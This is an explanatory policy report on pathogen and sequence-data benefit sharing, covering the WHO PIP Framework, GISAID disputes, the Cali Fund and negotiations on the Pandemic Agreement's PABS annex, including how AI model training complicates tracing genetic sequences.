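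John Lange, who had represented the United States in the dispute with Indonesia, told the workshop that "the beauty of the PIP Framework is that it is not a treaty." A treaty would have taken longer to bring into force, and some countries might never have joined it. But the Framework relies on contracts, which bind only the parties that sign them. A company that never takes the materials owes the WHO no vaccine, and the governments of countries with vaccine factories are not parties to the contracts.

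### The yearly payment

Companies that make influenza vaccines, drugs or tests and use the WHO influenza network have paid into a common fund since 2012. Their annual contributions are meant to total half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010. The WHO sets each company's share according to its nature and capacities, after consulting the industry and an advisory group of 18 independent experts.

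The payment is separate from the SMTA2 contract. A company owes its share because it uses the network, whether or not it has promised any vaccine, and companies pay even in years without a pandemic. The payment is not legally enforceable in the way a supply contract is, because a resolution cannot oblige a private company to pay.

In Intellectual Property Watch's *World Health Assembly Pandemic Flu Framework Clears Committee* (2013), Keiji Fukuda of the WHO said the plan was to spend about 70% of the Framework's money on preparing for a pandemic and 30% on responding to one. Of the money for preparation, 70% was to go to laboratories and surveillance. By 2024 the WHO was also using a small part of the money to run the Framework, including negotiating contracts.

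WHO's *Influenza* (2024) put the contribution at $28 million a year. That is still almost exactly half of the network's 2010 costs, even though the Framework provides for the payment to change with those costs. Inflation has therefore reduced what the money can buy.

### Results so far

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* marks the Framework's anniversary in 2026 and includes figures up to December 2025. It reports that WHO has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, collected $350 million from companies, signed more than 100 SMTA2 contracts and supported 86 countries. The contracts provide for up to five million courses of antiviral medicine and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

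The total number of contracts overstates how many companies have promised products. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) counts 19 contracts with makers of pandemic products, eight of them signed in 2025, so most of the others must be with research institutes and other users that have no vaccines or drugs to offer. The 19 contracts cover more than 900 million doses of vaccine, as well as antivirals, diagnostics and syringes.

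The protection 11% would give depends on how much vaccine the world could make. An analysis summarised in CIDRAP's *Global season flu vaccine production stable since 2019* estimates that existing factories could produce 4.13 billion doses of pandemic vaccine within 12 months in a moderate scenario and 8.26 billion in the best case. Low- and middle-income countries had roughly 6.6 billion people in 2023, or 82% of the world's population. Each person would probably need two doses of a vaccine against a new H5N1 strain.

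| | Moderate case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| World production in 12 months | 4.13 billion doses | 8.26 billion doses |
| The WHO's 11% | 454 million doses | 909 million doses |
| People vaccinated with two doses each | 227 million | 454 million |
| Share of people in low- and middle-income countries | 3.4% | 6.9% |

If one dose were enough, these shares would double to about 7% and 14%. The WHO's figure of more than 900 million doses matches the best case, so companies might produce only half as many in a more ordinary year. The doses would also arrive over the year rather than all at the start, and the WHO or the receiving countries would have to pay for those that companies had reserved rather than donated.

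A few hundred million doses could still protect many health workers and some of the people at greatest risk. The 6.6 billion people include those in China and other middle-income countries that make influenza vaccine, so the WHO could concentrate the doses on countries without their own supply. Low-income countries have no influenza vaccine factories, and lower-middle-income countries have only 0.53% of the world's capacity to make pandemic vaccine. The set-aside may be these countries' only early source of vaccine, but most of their people would have to wait.

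The yearly contribution has already paid for laboratories, surveillance, drug regulation and pandemic planning. Egypt's drug regulator, for example, credits support through the Framework with helping it become the first in Africa to reach the WHO's third level of maturity for regulating both vaccines and medicines. That claim comes from a recipient of the support, on a WHO web page, and the Framework's money usually adds to other funds, so it is hard to tell how much of such progress the Framework caused.

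### Whether the contracts favour companies

The legal scholar Michelle Rourke (2019) argues that the contracts secure access to viruses more reliably than they secure benefits for the countries that supply them. Under SMTA1, the WHO receives the virus, and under SMTA2, the manufacturer does, both before or early in a pandemic. The manufacturer's main obligation in return is to the WHO and falls due later, when every government will want the same vaccine. Because the supplying country has no contract with the manufacturer, it has no contractual claim against the manufacturer if the vaccine never comes.

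Eccleston-Turner and Rourke (2021), in *Arguments Against the Inequitable Distribution of Vaccines*, add that the WHO and each manufacturer must still negotiate much of these "standard" agreements, including liability, warranties, the length of the contract, how either side can end it and which country's law applies, whereas countries hand over their viruses on fixed terms. A manufacturer that dislikes the WHO's terms can refuse to sign and sell its vaccine elsewhere, while the WHO has few other suppliers.

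Countries also have weak incentives to share. The WHO distributes vaccine according to public health need, so a government that shares its viruses promptly gets no extra doses, and one that withholds them may still receive some. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke regard this as a basic flaw, because a trade is supposed to reward whoever supplies the goods. They would prefer to decouple the two, sharing viruses freely for research and guaranteeing access to vaccines separately as a human right.

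Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Direct contracts between countries and companies would bring back the case-by-case bargaining that the Framework was meant to replace, and a small country would have less power in those talks than the WHO. Marie Wilke, whom Eccleston-Turner and Rourke quote, argues that the WHO's role makes negotiations fairer for this reason. Allocating vaccine by need is also easy to defend, since a country with no unusual viruses still has people who could die in a pandemic.

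Rourke's point about timing is harder to answer. Arbitration might establish that a company had broken its promise, but the pandemic could be over by then. Decoupling would not solve this either, because any separate guarantee of vaccines would also have to hold when supplies were shortest.

### Seasonal influenza and sequence data

Most of the network's work is on seasonal viruses, which the PIP Framework does not cover. At the 2018 workshop, Anne Huvos, who manages the Framework for the WHO, said these viruses came under the Nagoya Protocol. Countries apply the Protocol, a 2010 supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity, through their own differing laws. Huvos described an emerging crisis in which some seasonal viruses were not reaching the WHO in time for the meetings to choose vaccine strains.

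This could also weaken preparations for a pandemic. Arnold Monto, an epidemiologist at the University of Michigan, told the workshop that manufacturers could not produce pandemic vaccine without an existing system for making seasonal vaccine. Companies would use the same factories and many of the same methods. Huvos wanted governments to agree on rules for seasonal influenza before they turned to other pathogens.

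Under the Framework, laboratories should share genetic sequence data quickly with one another and with the laboratory that supplied the virus. But the Framework's definition of biological materials includes RNA taken from a virus and leaves out sequence data. A company that works from a downloaded sequence has therefore received no material and does not have to sign SMTA2. In 2011 governments could not agree on what to do about this and asked the director-general to consult the advisory group.

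Huvos said in 2018 that the problem was still hypothetical for vaccines because regulatory procedures kept manufacturers dependent on physical viruses, but she warned that this could change. Messenger RNA vaccines make the risk more serious, since a manufacturer can design one from a sequence without growing the virus. If such vaccines took a large share of the market and their makers had no contracts, the WHO's 11% would shrink. Companies might still sign contracts voluntarily, however, or need a physical virus for testing.

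The second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* includes a 2019 amendment by the World Health Assembly that requires a contract for some indirect uses of the physical materials. The amendment closes one gap, but it does not cover companies that work only from sequence data.

### Export bans and competing orders

SMTA2 binds the manufacturer, but the government of the country where the factory is located can prevent it from keeping its promise by banning exports or claiming the first doses for its own people. The Framework does not commit governments to letting the WHO's share leave the country. The 2011 model contract also leaves the parties to negotiate the force majeure clause, which defines when outside events excuse a party from performing. Whether an export ban would excuse the manufacturer therefore depends on the terms it agreed with the WHO.

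During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, countries sent the new H1N1 virus to the WHO for surveillance and vaccine development without being promised anything in return, according to *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*. Rich countries had ordered much of the vaccine in advance, and Australia made its manufacturer CSL meet domestic needs before exporting doses to the United States. In the talks on virus sharing, developed countries had resisted binding promises to supply vaccine, reportedly in part to stay free to place advance orders. The eventual set-aside left about nine-tenths of production for them to compete for.

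Countries competed for vaccines on a larger scale during COVID-19. The WHO and its partners created COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines jointly for rich and poor countries, but many rich governments made their own deals with manufacturers. By March 2021, developed countries, with about 16% of the world's population, had ordered about 70% of that year's expected supply. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke write that rich countries offered companies attractive prices and protection from legal claims to get priority, and that their purchases reduced the number of doses COVAX could obtain in time. India, where COVAX's main supplier had its factories, largely stopped exporting vaccines in the spring of 2021 as its own cases surged.

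Governments can also divert supplies without banning exports of finished vaccine. The United States used priority-rated contracts under its Defense Production Act to move its orders to the front of the queue (Bown, 2023). Vaccine production depended on materials from several countries, and shortages of these materials limited output. Bown proposes that willing countries agree to enforceable limits on export restrictions as part of a pandemic treaty. This agreement would bind governments, which the PIP contracts leave out.

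The WHO has an advantage over COVAX because it has signed its influenza contracts before a pandemic and will not have to start bidding during one. Contracts with several manufacturers also reduce the damage from any single export ban. But experience in 2009 and 2021 suggests that governments would put their own populations first, and a contract with a company gives the WHO little power to stop them.

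### A promise that no pandemic has tested

No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so no manufacturer has yet had to deliver its share. This is the main criticism in GHF's *A Little Fairer is Not Good Enough*, which objects that negotiators still used the Framework as a model for the Pandemic Agreement. The 11% is what companies have agreed to in signed contracts, and nobody knows how much of it would reach poorer countries.

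The Framework's defenders point to what it has done even without a pandemic. Huvos told the 2018 workshop that the negotiations had begun to rebuild trust and had helped restart virus sharing. According to *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*, an expert review after five years called the Framework an "essential instrument" for pandemic preparedness. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat* (2026), Huvos calls it the "first and only functioning" global system of its kind for public health. Huvos runs the system she is praising, but the payments and contracts are real, and countries that supplied viruses had no comparable arrangement before 2011.

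The yearly contribution has the better record of the Framework's two main benefits. It has brought in money for more than a decade, and countries can use it without waiting for a disaster. The set-aside could be worth far more in a pandemic, but it depends on companies and governments keeping to the arrangement when that would be hardest for them.

Huvos also doubted that other diseases would be as easy to cover. Governments already knew influenza was a serious threat, they needed vaccines that could only be made using up-to-date viruses, and companies could make money from those vaccines. Before COVID-19, Solomon said he thought the world would need rules for all pathogens, but that it would probably take another crisis to start negotiations.

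## The Nagoya Protocol, GISAID and the Cali Fund: rules for sequence data

The Nagoya Protocol sets the rules for seasonal influenza and most other organisms outside the PIP Framework. The protocol, a 2010 supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity, took effect in October 2014. Its drafters had physical samples in mind, but laboratories have since come to rely more on genetic sequence data, and some countries have extended their permit laws to sequences. Influenza researchers instead built GISAID, a database whose users must accept conditions. In 2022 the Convention's members decided to create a common fund that companies would pay into while the data stayed free.

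### Permits country by country

The Protocol keeps the Convention's two conditions, prior informed consent and mutually agreed terms. Its main addition is a requirement that the user's own government check that people working on foreign genetic resources obtained them legally. A company in the European Union can therefore face penalties at home for using a bacterium it took from abroad without a permit.

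In the first half of 2026, 103 countries published reports on how this system had worked, the first such reports since the Protocol took effect. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, calculated that countries had received about $54 million in total, or roughly $6.2 million a year. Of the 65 countries that had access and benefit-sharing laws, only 22 reported receiving any money. The rest reported zero or left the question blank.

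India accounted for $35.1 million, almost two-thirds of the total. Costa Rica, South Africa, Indonesia and Brazil received most of the rest. Indonesia, whose complaint about H5N1 did much to bring these ideas into health policy, reported about $340,000 a year from all its genetic resources. By comparison, companies have paid $350 million under the PIP Framework since 2012 for the use of a single network of influenza laboratories.

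Covington advises companies on these laws, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of the new biodiversity fund, so the two lawyers have an interest in arguing for a simpler system. Their totals are probably still sound, because the Convention's secretariat arrived at similar ones. The figures leave out non-monetary benefits, such as training and shared research. They also count what governments collected, which is more than what reached conservation. Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration between 2020 and May 2025, about 16% of all the money Brazil reported.

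Companies may spend more on following the rules than countries earn from them. Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that a large company spends between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year on staff and tracking systems to handle more than a hundred national laws. They estimate that a few companies each spend over $10 million, more than all the reporting countries together receive. These estimates come from their own legal practice, and no public data exist to check them.

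Their view that companies are not dodging payment calls for the same caution, because lawyers see the companies that pay for legal advice, and a company that ignores the Protocol has little reason to hire them. Their other explanation for the low yield is more convincing. A contract for each resource makes sense when one plant leads to one very profitable medicine, but that is rare. Most research draws on many organisms, and most of it never produces a product.

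### Whether permits slowed influenza sharing

Under the Protocol, countries must "pay due regard" to health emergencies when they write their access laws, and may speed up access in such cases. The Protocol does not apply to resources covered by a specialised agreement. EU law treats the PIP Framework as one of these agreements, so the permit rules do not apply to pandemic influenza viruses in the EU, but seasonal influenza viruses have no such exemption.

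The comparison is rough, but nearly all the countries that reported human cases of animal influenza in 2020 and 2021 shared the virus under the Framework's fixed terms, while some seasonal viruses were reaching the WHO too late, as Huvos had warned in 2018. National centres are supposed to send recent samples, so a two-month wait for a permit can leave a sample too old to be of much use.

In a 2016 study, the WHO's secretariat warned that differing national laws and case-by-case contracts could slow or limit the sharing of pathogens, though it also saw a chance to agree on fair terms before an emergency. Delays in getting Zika samples from Brazil that year bore out the warning. Much of the other evidence comes from parties with a stake in easier access, such as Covington, whose 2023 study Strobeyko cites.

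Permits have held up some shipments, but this evidence does not establish how often they caused a delay, rather than customs, shipping costs or a shortage of staff, or that any season's vaccine was a worse match as a result. The delays are still a good reason to exempt influenza from case-by-case bargaining, because the network has little time to spare, even if the total harm so far has been small.

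### Open databases and GISAID

A permit law that covers sequences is hard to apply once the sequence is online. Of the 22 countries that reported income under the Protocol, 14, including India and Brazil, have laws that cover sequence data as well as physical material. But a scientist in another country can download an Indian sequence without dealing with India. In practice, the databases' own policies determine who can use a sequence and on what terms.

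The largest open collection is the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration, made up of GenBank in the United States and partner databases in Europe and Japan, which copy one another's contents. Anyone can download the data without an account, republish them or build software on them, and contributors cannot attach conditions. This suits researchers who need to combine large amounts of data. However, a well-equipped foreign laboratory can analyse a sequence and publish before its contributors do, and the country that supplied it may never find out who used it.

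GISAID grew out of a proposal that influenza researchers published in *Nature* in August 2006. At the time, laboratories kept many H5N1 sequences in a password-protected database that only a small number of scientists could access. GISAID would let in anyone who agreed to its terms. Users register under their own names and promise to credit both the laboratory that collected the specimen and the one that sequenced it. They must also try to involve those laboratories in their work.

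| | Open databases | GISAID |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anonymous download | Registration under a real name |
| Credit to the supplier | Scientific custom | A condition of use |
| Passing data on | Allowed | Only to other registered users |
| If a user misbehaves | No account to withdraw | GISAID can suspend access |

The other terms depend on the ban on redistributing data. If one user could copy the database to a public website, everyone else could use the data without accepting any terms. The PIP Framework's contract for companies limits onward transfers of viruses for the same reason.

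These terms met one of Indonesia's main complaints, and the country shared H5N1 sequences through GISAID while still withholding most samples. China used the database in 2013 to release the first sequences of H7N9, a new bird flu that was infecting people, and again in January 2020 for the virus that causes COVID-19. By 2023 GISAID held more than 15 million genomes of that virus.

It is harder to tell how much of this sharing GISAID's terms brought about. Indonesia had put its H5N1 sequences in GenBank without conditions in 2006, so it did not always insist on protection. During COVID-19, every government had strong reasons to share apart from the terms. Still, users can easily offer credit and a chance of joint authorship, which matter a great deal to a laboratory that expects richer competitors to publish first. GISAID does not offer vaccines or money, so a country that wants those has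 to get them some other way.

### Disputes over how GISAID is run

GISAID's conditions depend on an organisation that can enforce them, and scientists have quarrelled with it over how it does so. An early dispute was about control of the database. In 2009 the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which hosted the data, disconnected the database from GISAID's website during a disagreement over their contract.

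The pandemic brought GISAID many more users and a broader objection to its rules. Early in 2021, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter urging colleagues to put coronavirus genomes in fully open databases. They argued that GISAID's ban on redistributing data made it harder to combine its sequences with other data and to publish results that others could check. Defenders of GISAID replied that some laboratories would share less, or later, if they lost its protection. Both concerns are reasonable, and which should weigh more depends on how many laboratories would hold back, which nobody has measured well.

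In March 2023 a group of scientists from several countries found that Chinese researchers had uploaded to GISAID genetic data from swabs taken at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. The group downloaded the data, contacted the Chinese researchers and told the WHO what it had found. GISAID then hid the data at the contributors' request. After the group published a report, GISAID temporarily suspended the scientists' access, saying they had pre-empted the contributors' own paper. The scientists replied that they had offered to collaborate.

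The case showed that a contributor could withdraw evidence about how the pandemic began and that GISAID could penalise people for discussing it, although on a narrow reading GISAID was keeping its promise to protect contributors from being scooped. The following month *Science* reported that other researchers had lost access without a clear explanation, or feared they would, and that outsiders found it difficult to establish who governed the organisation. GISAID writes the rules, decides who has broken them and imposes the penalty, and scientists who depend on its data have few places to appeal.

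Pathoplexus, a database that some researchers opened in 2024 as a compromise, lets contributors restrict how others publish on their sequences for up to a year, after which the data become fully open. This protects a laboratory while it writes its paper, but doesn't give the database permanent control. Strobeyko argues that states should leave access to pathogen sequences largely open and impose duties on users later, when they publish, apply for a patent or sell a product.

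### The Cali Fund

The Convention's members took up the problem of payment in Montreal in December 2022. They recognised that tracking every use of every sequence was impractical, and they wanted to keep data open. According to NatureFinance's *Five Key Takeaways*, they agreed in Montreal to set up a multilateral mechanism with a global fund, and at their next conference, in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, they worked out how it would operate. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025.

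The mechanism decouples benefit-sharing from access to the data, which stays free. A company needs no permit from the fund to download a sequence, and nobody has to work out which country's sequence led to which product. Companies pay according to their size and line of business. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke had wanted a similar separation for influenza, but with guaranteed vaccines instead of payments.

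The indicative rate is 1% of a company's yearly profit or 0.1% of its revenue. The 2024 decision lists the sectors that should contribute, including pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, food supplements, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology and sequencing equipment. It also lists scientific and technical services related to sequence data, including artificial intelligence. The rates apply only to companies that exceed at least two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases do not have to pay.

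AI companies are a growing part of this market. Basecamp Research, a British firm, raised $140 million in 2026 to collect rare DNA and train models that design new therapies (Ingham, 2026, *Basecamp Research raises $140m to train AI on the world's rarest DNA*). Its investors include Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia.

But payments to the Cali Fund are voluntary. Its designers had mentioned the possibility of a billion dollars a year. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reported that by 20 October 2026 the fund had received $7,085: $5,000 from the British firm Prozomix, $1,085 from the Belgian company E-BIOM and $1,000 from TierraViva AI, also British. Two other companies had pledged a further $3,571.

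### What one company would pay

A drug maker with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would pay $20 million at 1% of profit, or $10 million at 0.1% of revenue. If it can choose, it will pay on revenue. The two sums are equal when profit is 10% of revenue, so a seed company with a 5% margin would pay less on profit.

The drug maker's $10 million would be about 1,400 times what the fund had received by October 2026, and more than all countries together report earning in a year under the Nagoya Protocol. A hundred payments of that size would raise the $1 billion the designers had hoped for.

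A young AI company could pay nothing. Suppose it has raised $100 million from investors and trained a model on millions of sequences, but has only $2 million in sales and no profit. Money from investors counts as neither revenue nor profit, so the company exceeds the limit on assets but not those on sales and profit, and falls below the threshold. Even without the threshold, it would owe at most $2,000. If it later licenses its model to drug makers, it will owe more, possibly years after it used the data.

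### Why companies have not paid

Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told AFP, which wrote the Straits Times report, that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. The decision invites governments to pass laws or offer incentives to change this. Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said no country had such a law or was discussing one.

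Companies also fear paying twice. A company that contributes to the fund is supposed to receive a certificate, but a country with its own law on sequence data might reject the certificate and ask for a separate payment. This concern is fair, because many of the countries that collect money under the Protocol have such laws. Companies also want safeguards on how the fund will spend their money.

The pharmaceutical industry's main federation, the IFPMA, goes further, telling AFP that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines. Sherrington and Healy (2026), who investigated the industry's lobbying, report that the federation had called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The federation is right that the charge is crude, since a company pays on its whole revenue even if sequence data played only a small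 part in most of its products. But a more precise calculation would bring back the tracking that governments had set out to avoid.

Companies pay the PIP Framework's yearly contribution even though it is not legally enforceable either. One likely reason is that there are few influenza vaccine makers, they know one another, and the WHO assigns each a share. They also need the network to send them new viruses every year. By contrast, nobody can withhold open sequence data from a company that fails to pay.

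Van Vooren and Gevrenova cite a draft study published by the Convention's secretariat that estimates the mechanism could raise between $5 million and $1 billion a year. Reaching the upper end would require clear rules on who should pay, how much, and whether payment releases a company from national laws.

### The outcome in Yerevan

The Convention's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that they approved all the major negotiating texts and that the Cali Fund remained nearly empty. The Convention secretariat's closing announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), listed nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding from other sources and did not mention the Cali Fund.

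The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision by the conference president, kept the payment rates and left the mechanism voluntary. It proposed a working group to develop the mechanism further and report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. It also proposed a study of other ways to charge companies, including payments tied to particular products and services. Delegates could still amend the draft before adopting it.

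To encourage contributions, the draft supported a trial of yearly certificates for companies that pay. But it left national access laws unchanged and asked governments what they would need to do to recognise the certificates. Until they answer, a company cannot be sure that its certificate will protect it from having to pay again under national law.

The draft also set out how the committee could distribute money before governments adopt a permanent formula in 2028, if the fund first reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it held in October. Half would go to developing countries and countries in economic transition, mostly according to a biodiversity index, with smaller parts divided equally or by national income. The other half would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

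None of these shares depends on how many sequences a country has supplied. This keeps the system simple, but it gives a government no extra reason to share a virus. The money is also for conservation, so a country that publishes the genome of a dangerous pathogen gets no claim on any vaccine developed from it. Even if companies paid into the Cali Fund in full, it would not address Indonesia's original complaint.

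Campaigners worry more about the loss of control. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, said in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the mechanism must not become another way to extract genetic resources from poorer countries without their prior informed consent. Decoupling weakens that consent, because a country that leaves its data open can no longer refuse a particular user. In return, the country was supposed to get a share of a large and steady income, but that income has not arrived.

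### Tracing a sequence through a trained model

A sequence is harder to trace than a physical sample, but there is some evidence to follow. Databases give each entry a number that scientists can cite, and since 2023 the open databases have asked contributors of new sequences to state where and when they collected the material. If a company sells an enzyme, an investigator can compare the enzyme's sequence with those in the databases and may find a close match from a particular country.

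Training a model removes much of that evidence. Each of the millions of training sequences slightly adjusts the same set of weights. When the model later proposes a new enzyme, it may combine patterns that occur in thousands of organisms, and the result may not closely resemble any of them. In principle, the developer could measure one sequence's contribution by training the model again without it and comparing the results. But the difference would usually be too small to detect, and the extra training would cost far more than any royalty. Researchers can estimate the influence of training data more quickly, but the estimates are approximate and would be hard to defend in a dispute over money.

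Even a perfect method might not be worth using. If a product earned $1 million in royalties and the developer divided it equally among 100 million training sequences, the payment would be one cent per sequence. Finding and paying the owners would cost more than they received.

Establishing which data a developer used at all is much easier, since the developer can keep a list, but outsiders cannot easily check that list when the database allows anonymous downloads. GISAID registers its users but cannot see what they do with the data on their own computers. It also bans them from passing the data on, but it is unclear whether publishing a trained model's weights would break that rule, since the model is not a copy of the database but may be able to reproduce parts of it. Under federated access, the data stay with their holder and users send queries, so the holder would at least have a record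 of each use.

Strobeyko's proposal to attach duties to patents and products could work better here than controlling downloads. A company applying for a patent on an AI-designed enzyme could be required to disclose which model it used and what kind of data the model was trained on. This would show that the company owed something, but not how much it owed each country.

The Cali Fund's flat rate avoids the problem of dividing credit, because it depends only on whether a company uses sequence data. But several companies may be involved in turning the data into a product. One might train a model on public sequences, a second pay to use the model to design a drug, and a third manufacture and sell it. The 2024 decision covers companies that benefit from sequence data "directly or indirectly", which could include all three, or only the first. The Yerevan draft invited governments and others to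 submit views on what the phrase means.

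## The WHO Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

The Cali Fund pays for conservation, so countries that want vaccines in return for their virus samples have sought them through the WHO. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that would extend the PIP Framework's exchange of viruses for vaccines from influenza to other pathogens with pandemic potential. But governments left the detailed rules to a later annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), and no country can sign the treaty until the Assembly adopts the annex. Governments missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and now aim to finish it by May 2027.

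### What governments adopted in 2025

The treaty took three years to negotiate. The United States stayed away from the final sessions after President Trump announced that it would leave the WHO. According to *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025), the last dispute was over whether companies could be required to share their manufacturing know-how. Negotiators settled it with a footnote defining the phrase "as mutually agreed". Slovakia then unexpectedly demanded a vote in committee, where 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained.

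Article 12 contains the main promise to countries that supply pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to provide the WHO with 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests as they produce them. They would donate at least 10% of production and supply the rest of the 20% at affordable prices, under legally binding contracts (Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*). The 20% target is about twice the share that vaccine makers have promised under the PIP Framework.

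Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had taken part on these terms, the WHO would have received about 2.2 billion doses, at least half of them free. If the companies that made half of the doses had stayed out, it would have received 1.1 billion. Article 12 refers to "participating" manufacturers but does not specify what would make a company participate.

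The 20% target applies only in a "pandemic emergency", a level of alert that governments added to the International Health Regulations in 2024. It covers diseases that are spreading widely, or probably will, and that threaten to overwhelm health systems. The WHO's older alert, the public health emergency of international concern, has a lower threshold, and the WHO has used it for Ebola and mpox. One question for the annex is what manufacturers should have to provide in these smaller emergencies.

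Under Article 33, countries cannot sign the treaty until the Assembly has adopted the annex. At least 60 countries must then ratify the treaty before it takes effect, which could take years. Because the annex comes first, no government has to accept a duty to share pathogens before it knows what it will get in return. Waiting for the annex also delays the rest of the treaty, including its rules on preventing outbreaks and on supply chains. Américo Zampetti, the European Union's chief negotiator, complained in September 2026 that the annex was keeping the whole agreement "hostage".

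### From the missed deadline to November 2026

A working group open to all WHO members began work on the annex in July 2025. According to Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026) in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, the group's leaders produced a seven-page draft in October, which grew to 37 pages as delegations put their own wording back in. In December more than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts for companies to sign. By January 2026 negotiators had agreed on little beyond some wording about which pathogens to cover and how the treaty's members would oversee the system.

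Negotiators extended a session in March but had still not agreed on the annex by 1 May, when WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time. On 22 May the World Health Assembly gave them another year.

The ninth session ended in Geneva on 13 November without an agreement, and further rounds are due in January, February and March 2027. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported that the Brazilian co-chair saw considerable progress on both access and benefits, and that his French colleague praised the constructive mood. This progress is hard for outsiders to judge because the talks are held in private. Chairs also have an interest in sounding hopeful, and in May they had already said the talks were moving in the right direction.

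The main division is between the EU and an alliance of the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, a bloc of 33 developing countries. The alliance wants companies to sign standard contracts before they get access to pathogens. It has also asked for subscription payments, compulsory technology transfer and licences that let other manufacturers make pandemic products. High-income countries want sequence data to stay open and worry that heavy obligations would discourage companies from investing.

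Zampetti called the alliance's demands a "transactional approach" that was unlikely to produce good results (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). A week later, Indonesia replied on behalf of the Group for Equity that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had promised (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia had made much the same argument about H5N1 in 2007.

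### The African federated model

In July 2026 the Africa Group and the EU each put forward a practical design. The African one would keep genetic sequences on computers that the supplying country has chosen, and let researchers analyse them there without downloading them. *The Federated Model* sets out the steps:

1. A national laboratory sends a physical sample to a reference laboratory, which may be abroad, under a standard material transfer agreement. The sample carries a permanent identifier, which passes to the genetic sequence when the laboratory reads it.
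2. The sequence goes to a "node", the computer system that will hold it. A country can run its own node, share one with its region or choose a recognised international host.
3. The WHO keeps a catalogue of what each node holds. The catalogue contains no samples or sequences.
4. A user registers once, accepts a data access agreement and sends a query. The node runs the analysis on its own computers, logs it and returns only the results, such as a family tree of related viruses.
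5. A manufacturer also signs a contract with the WHO, promising 10% of its production as a donation and 10% at cost.

Because the manufacturer owes the same 20% whichever country's data it used, nobody has to work out which sequence led to which vaccine. But the WHO distributes the products according to need, so a country that shares quickly gets no extra doses, as under the PIP Framework. A user who breaks the rules could receive a warning or lose access, and the treaty's members could take up serious cases.

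Critics, including the EU, say a central system could slow research. The Africa Group replies that the European Genomic Data Infrastructure, a network covering 22 countries, answers similar queries in 5 to 30 minutes. That network was built for human genomes, which have to stay in place to protect patients' privacy, so it shows that the technology works. However, the figure covers only the time a query takes to run. The African proposal relies on a conference of the treaty's members to approve faster access during an emergency, and that approval may take longer than the query.

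Experience with influenza also supports the concern about speed. The PIP Framework requires a contract before a virus leaves the network, and Morich and colleagues report that this slowed sharing enough to affect public health. The WHO and its partners created a "shipment notice" that lets laboratories send a virus while the recipient is still negotiating the contract. A standard contract that companies sign before any outbreak would avoid much of this delay.

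The rule against downloads has a different problem, which is that some permitted results reveal the data. One is a list of variants, the places where a virus's genome differs from a known reference. Anyone with the complete list and the reference can rebuild most or all of the genome. A company designing a messenger RNA vaccine also needs the exact sequence of its target protein. A node would have to either release that sequence, which the company could then copy, or delay the vaccine.

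The design also assumes that no open copy exists elsewhere. A country outside the treaty could sequence the same virus from a sick traveller and publish the sequence. Zika's spread to Puerto Rico undercut Brazil's restrictions in a similar way. Pakistan's delegate argued in November that finding a sequence "somewhere" is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The difference matters to a company that wants to avoid legal trouble, but a published sequence would still be enough to start work on a vaccine.

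### The European hybrid model

Under the EU's design, countries could keep sharing pathogens through the several channels they already use. According to Cullinan's *Pandemic Talks* (2026), countries would send physical samples through a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, and sequences could go to different kinds of database, including open ones. Users would have legally binding obligations that depended on what kind of user they were and on whether the WHO had declared an international emergency or a pandemic. A university studying a virus in an ordinary year might therefore have much lighter obligations than a vaccine maker in a pandemic.

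In an earlier paper, the EU described contracts with manufacturers as both legally binding and "voluntarily concluded". A company could choose whether to sign, but would have to honour the contract once it did.

Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, an independent advocacy group, thinks the hybrid model best reflects how scientists work. They shared sequences on several platforms during recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. She adds that a hybrid system would still need enforceable duties to share benefits, and permanent identifiers to trace how people use the data.

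Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network objects that the EU's design would let some samples circulate without benefit-sharing conditions and let people use sequences anonymously. She argues that this violates Article 12, which puts access and benefits on an "equal footing". Her argument is reasonable given the treaty's wording, because countries would have a firm duty to share while companies could decline to promise anything. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November, called this imbalance "access by design and benefit by convenience".

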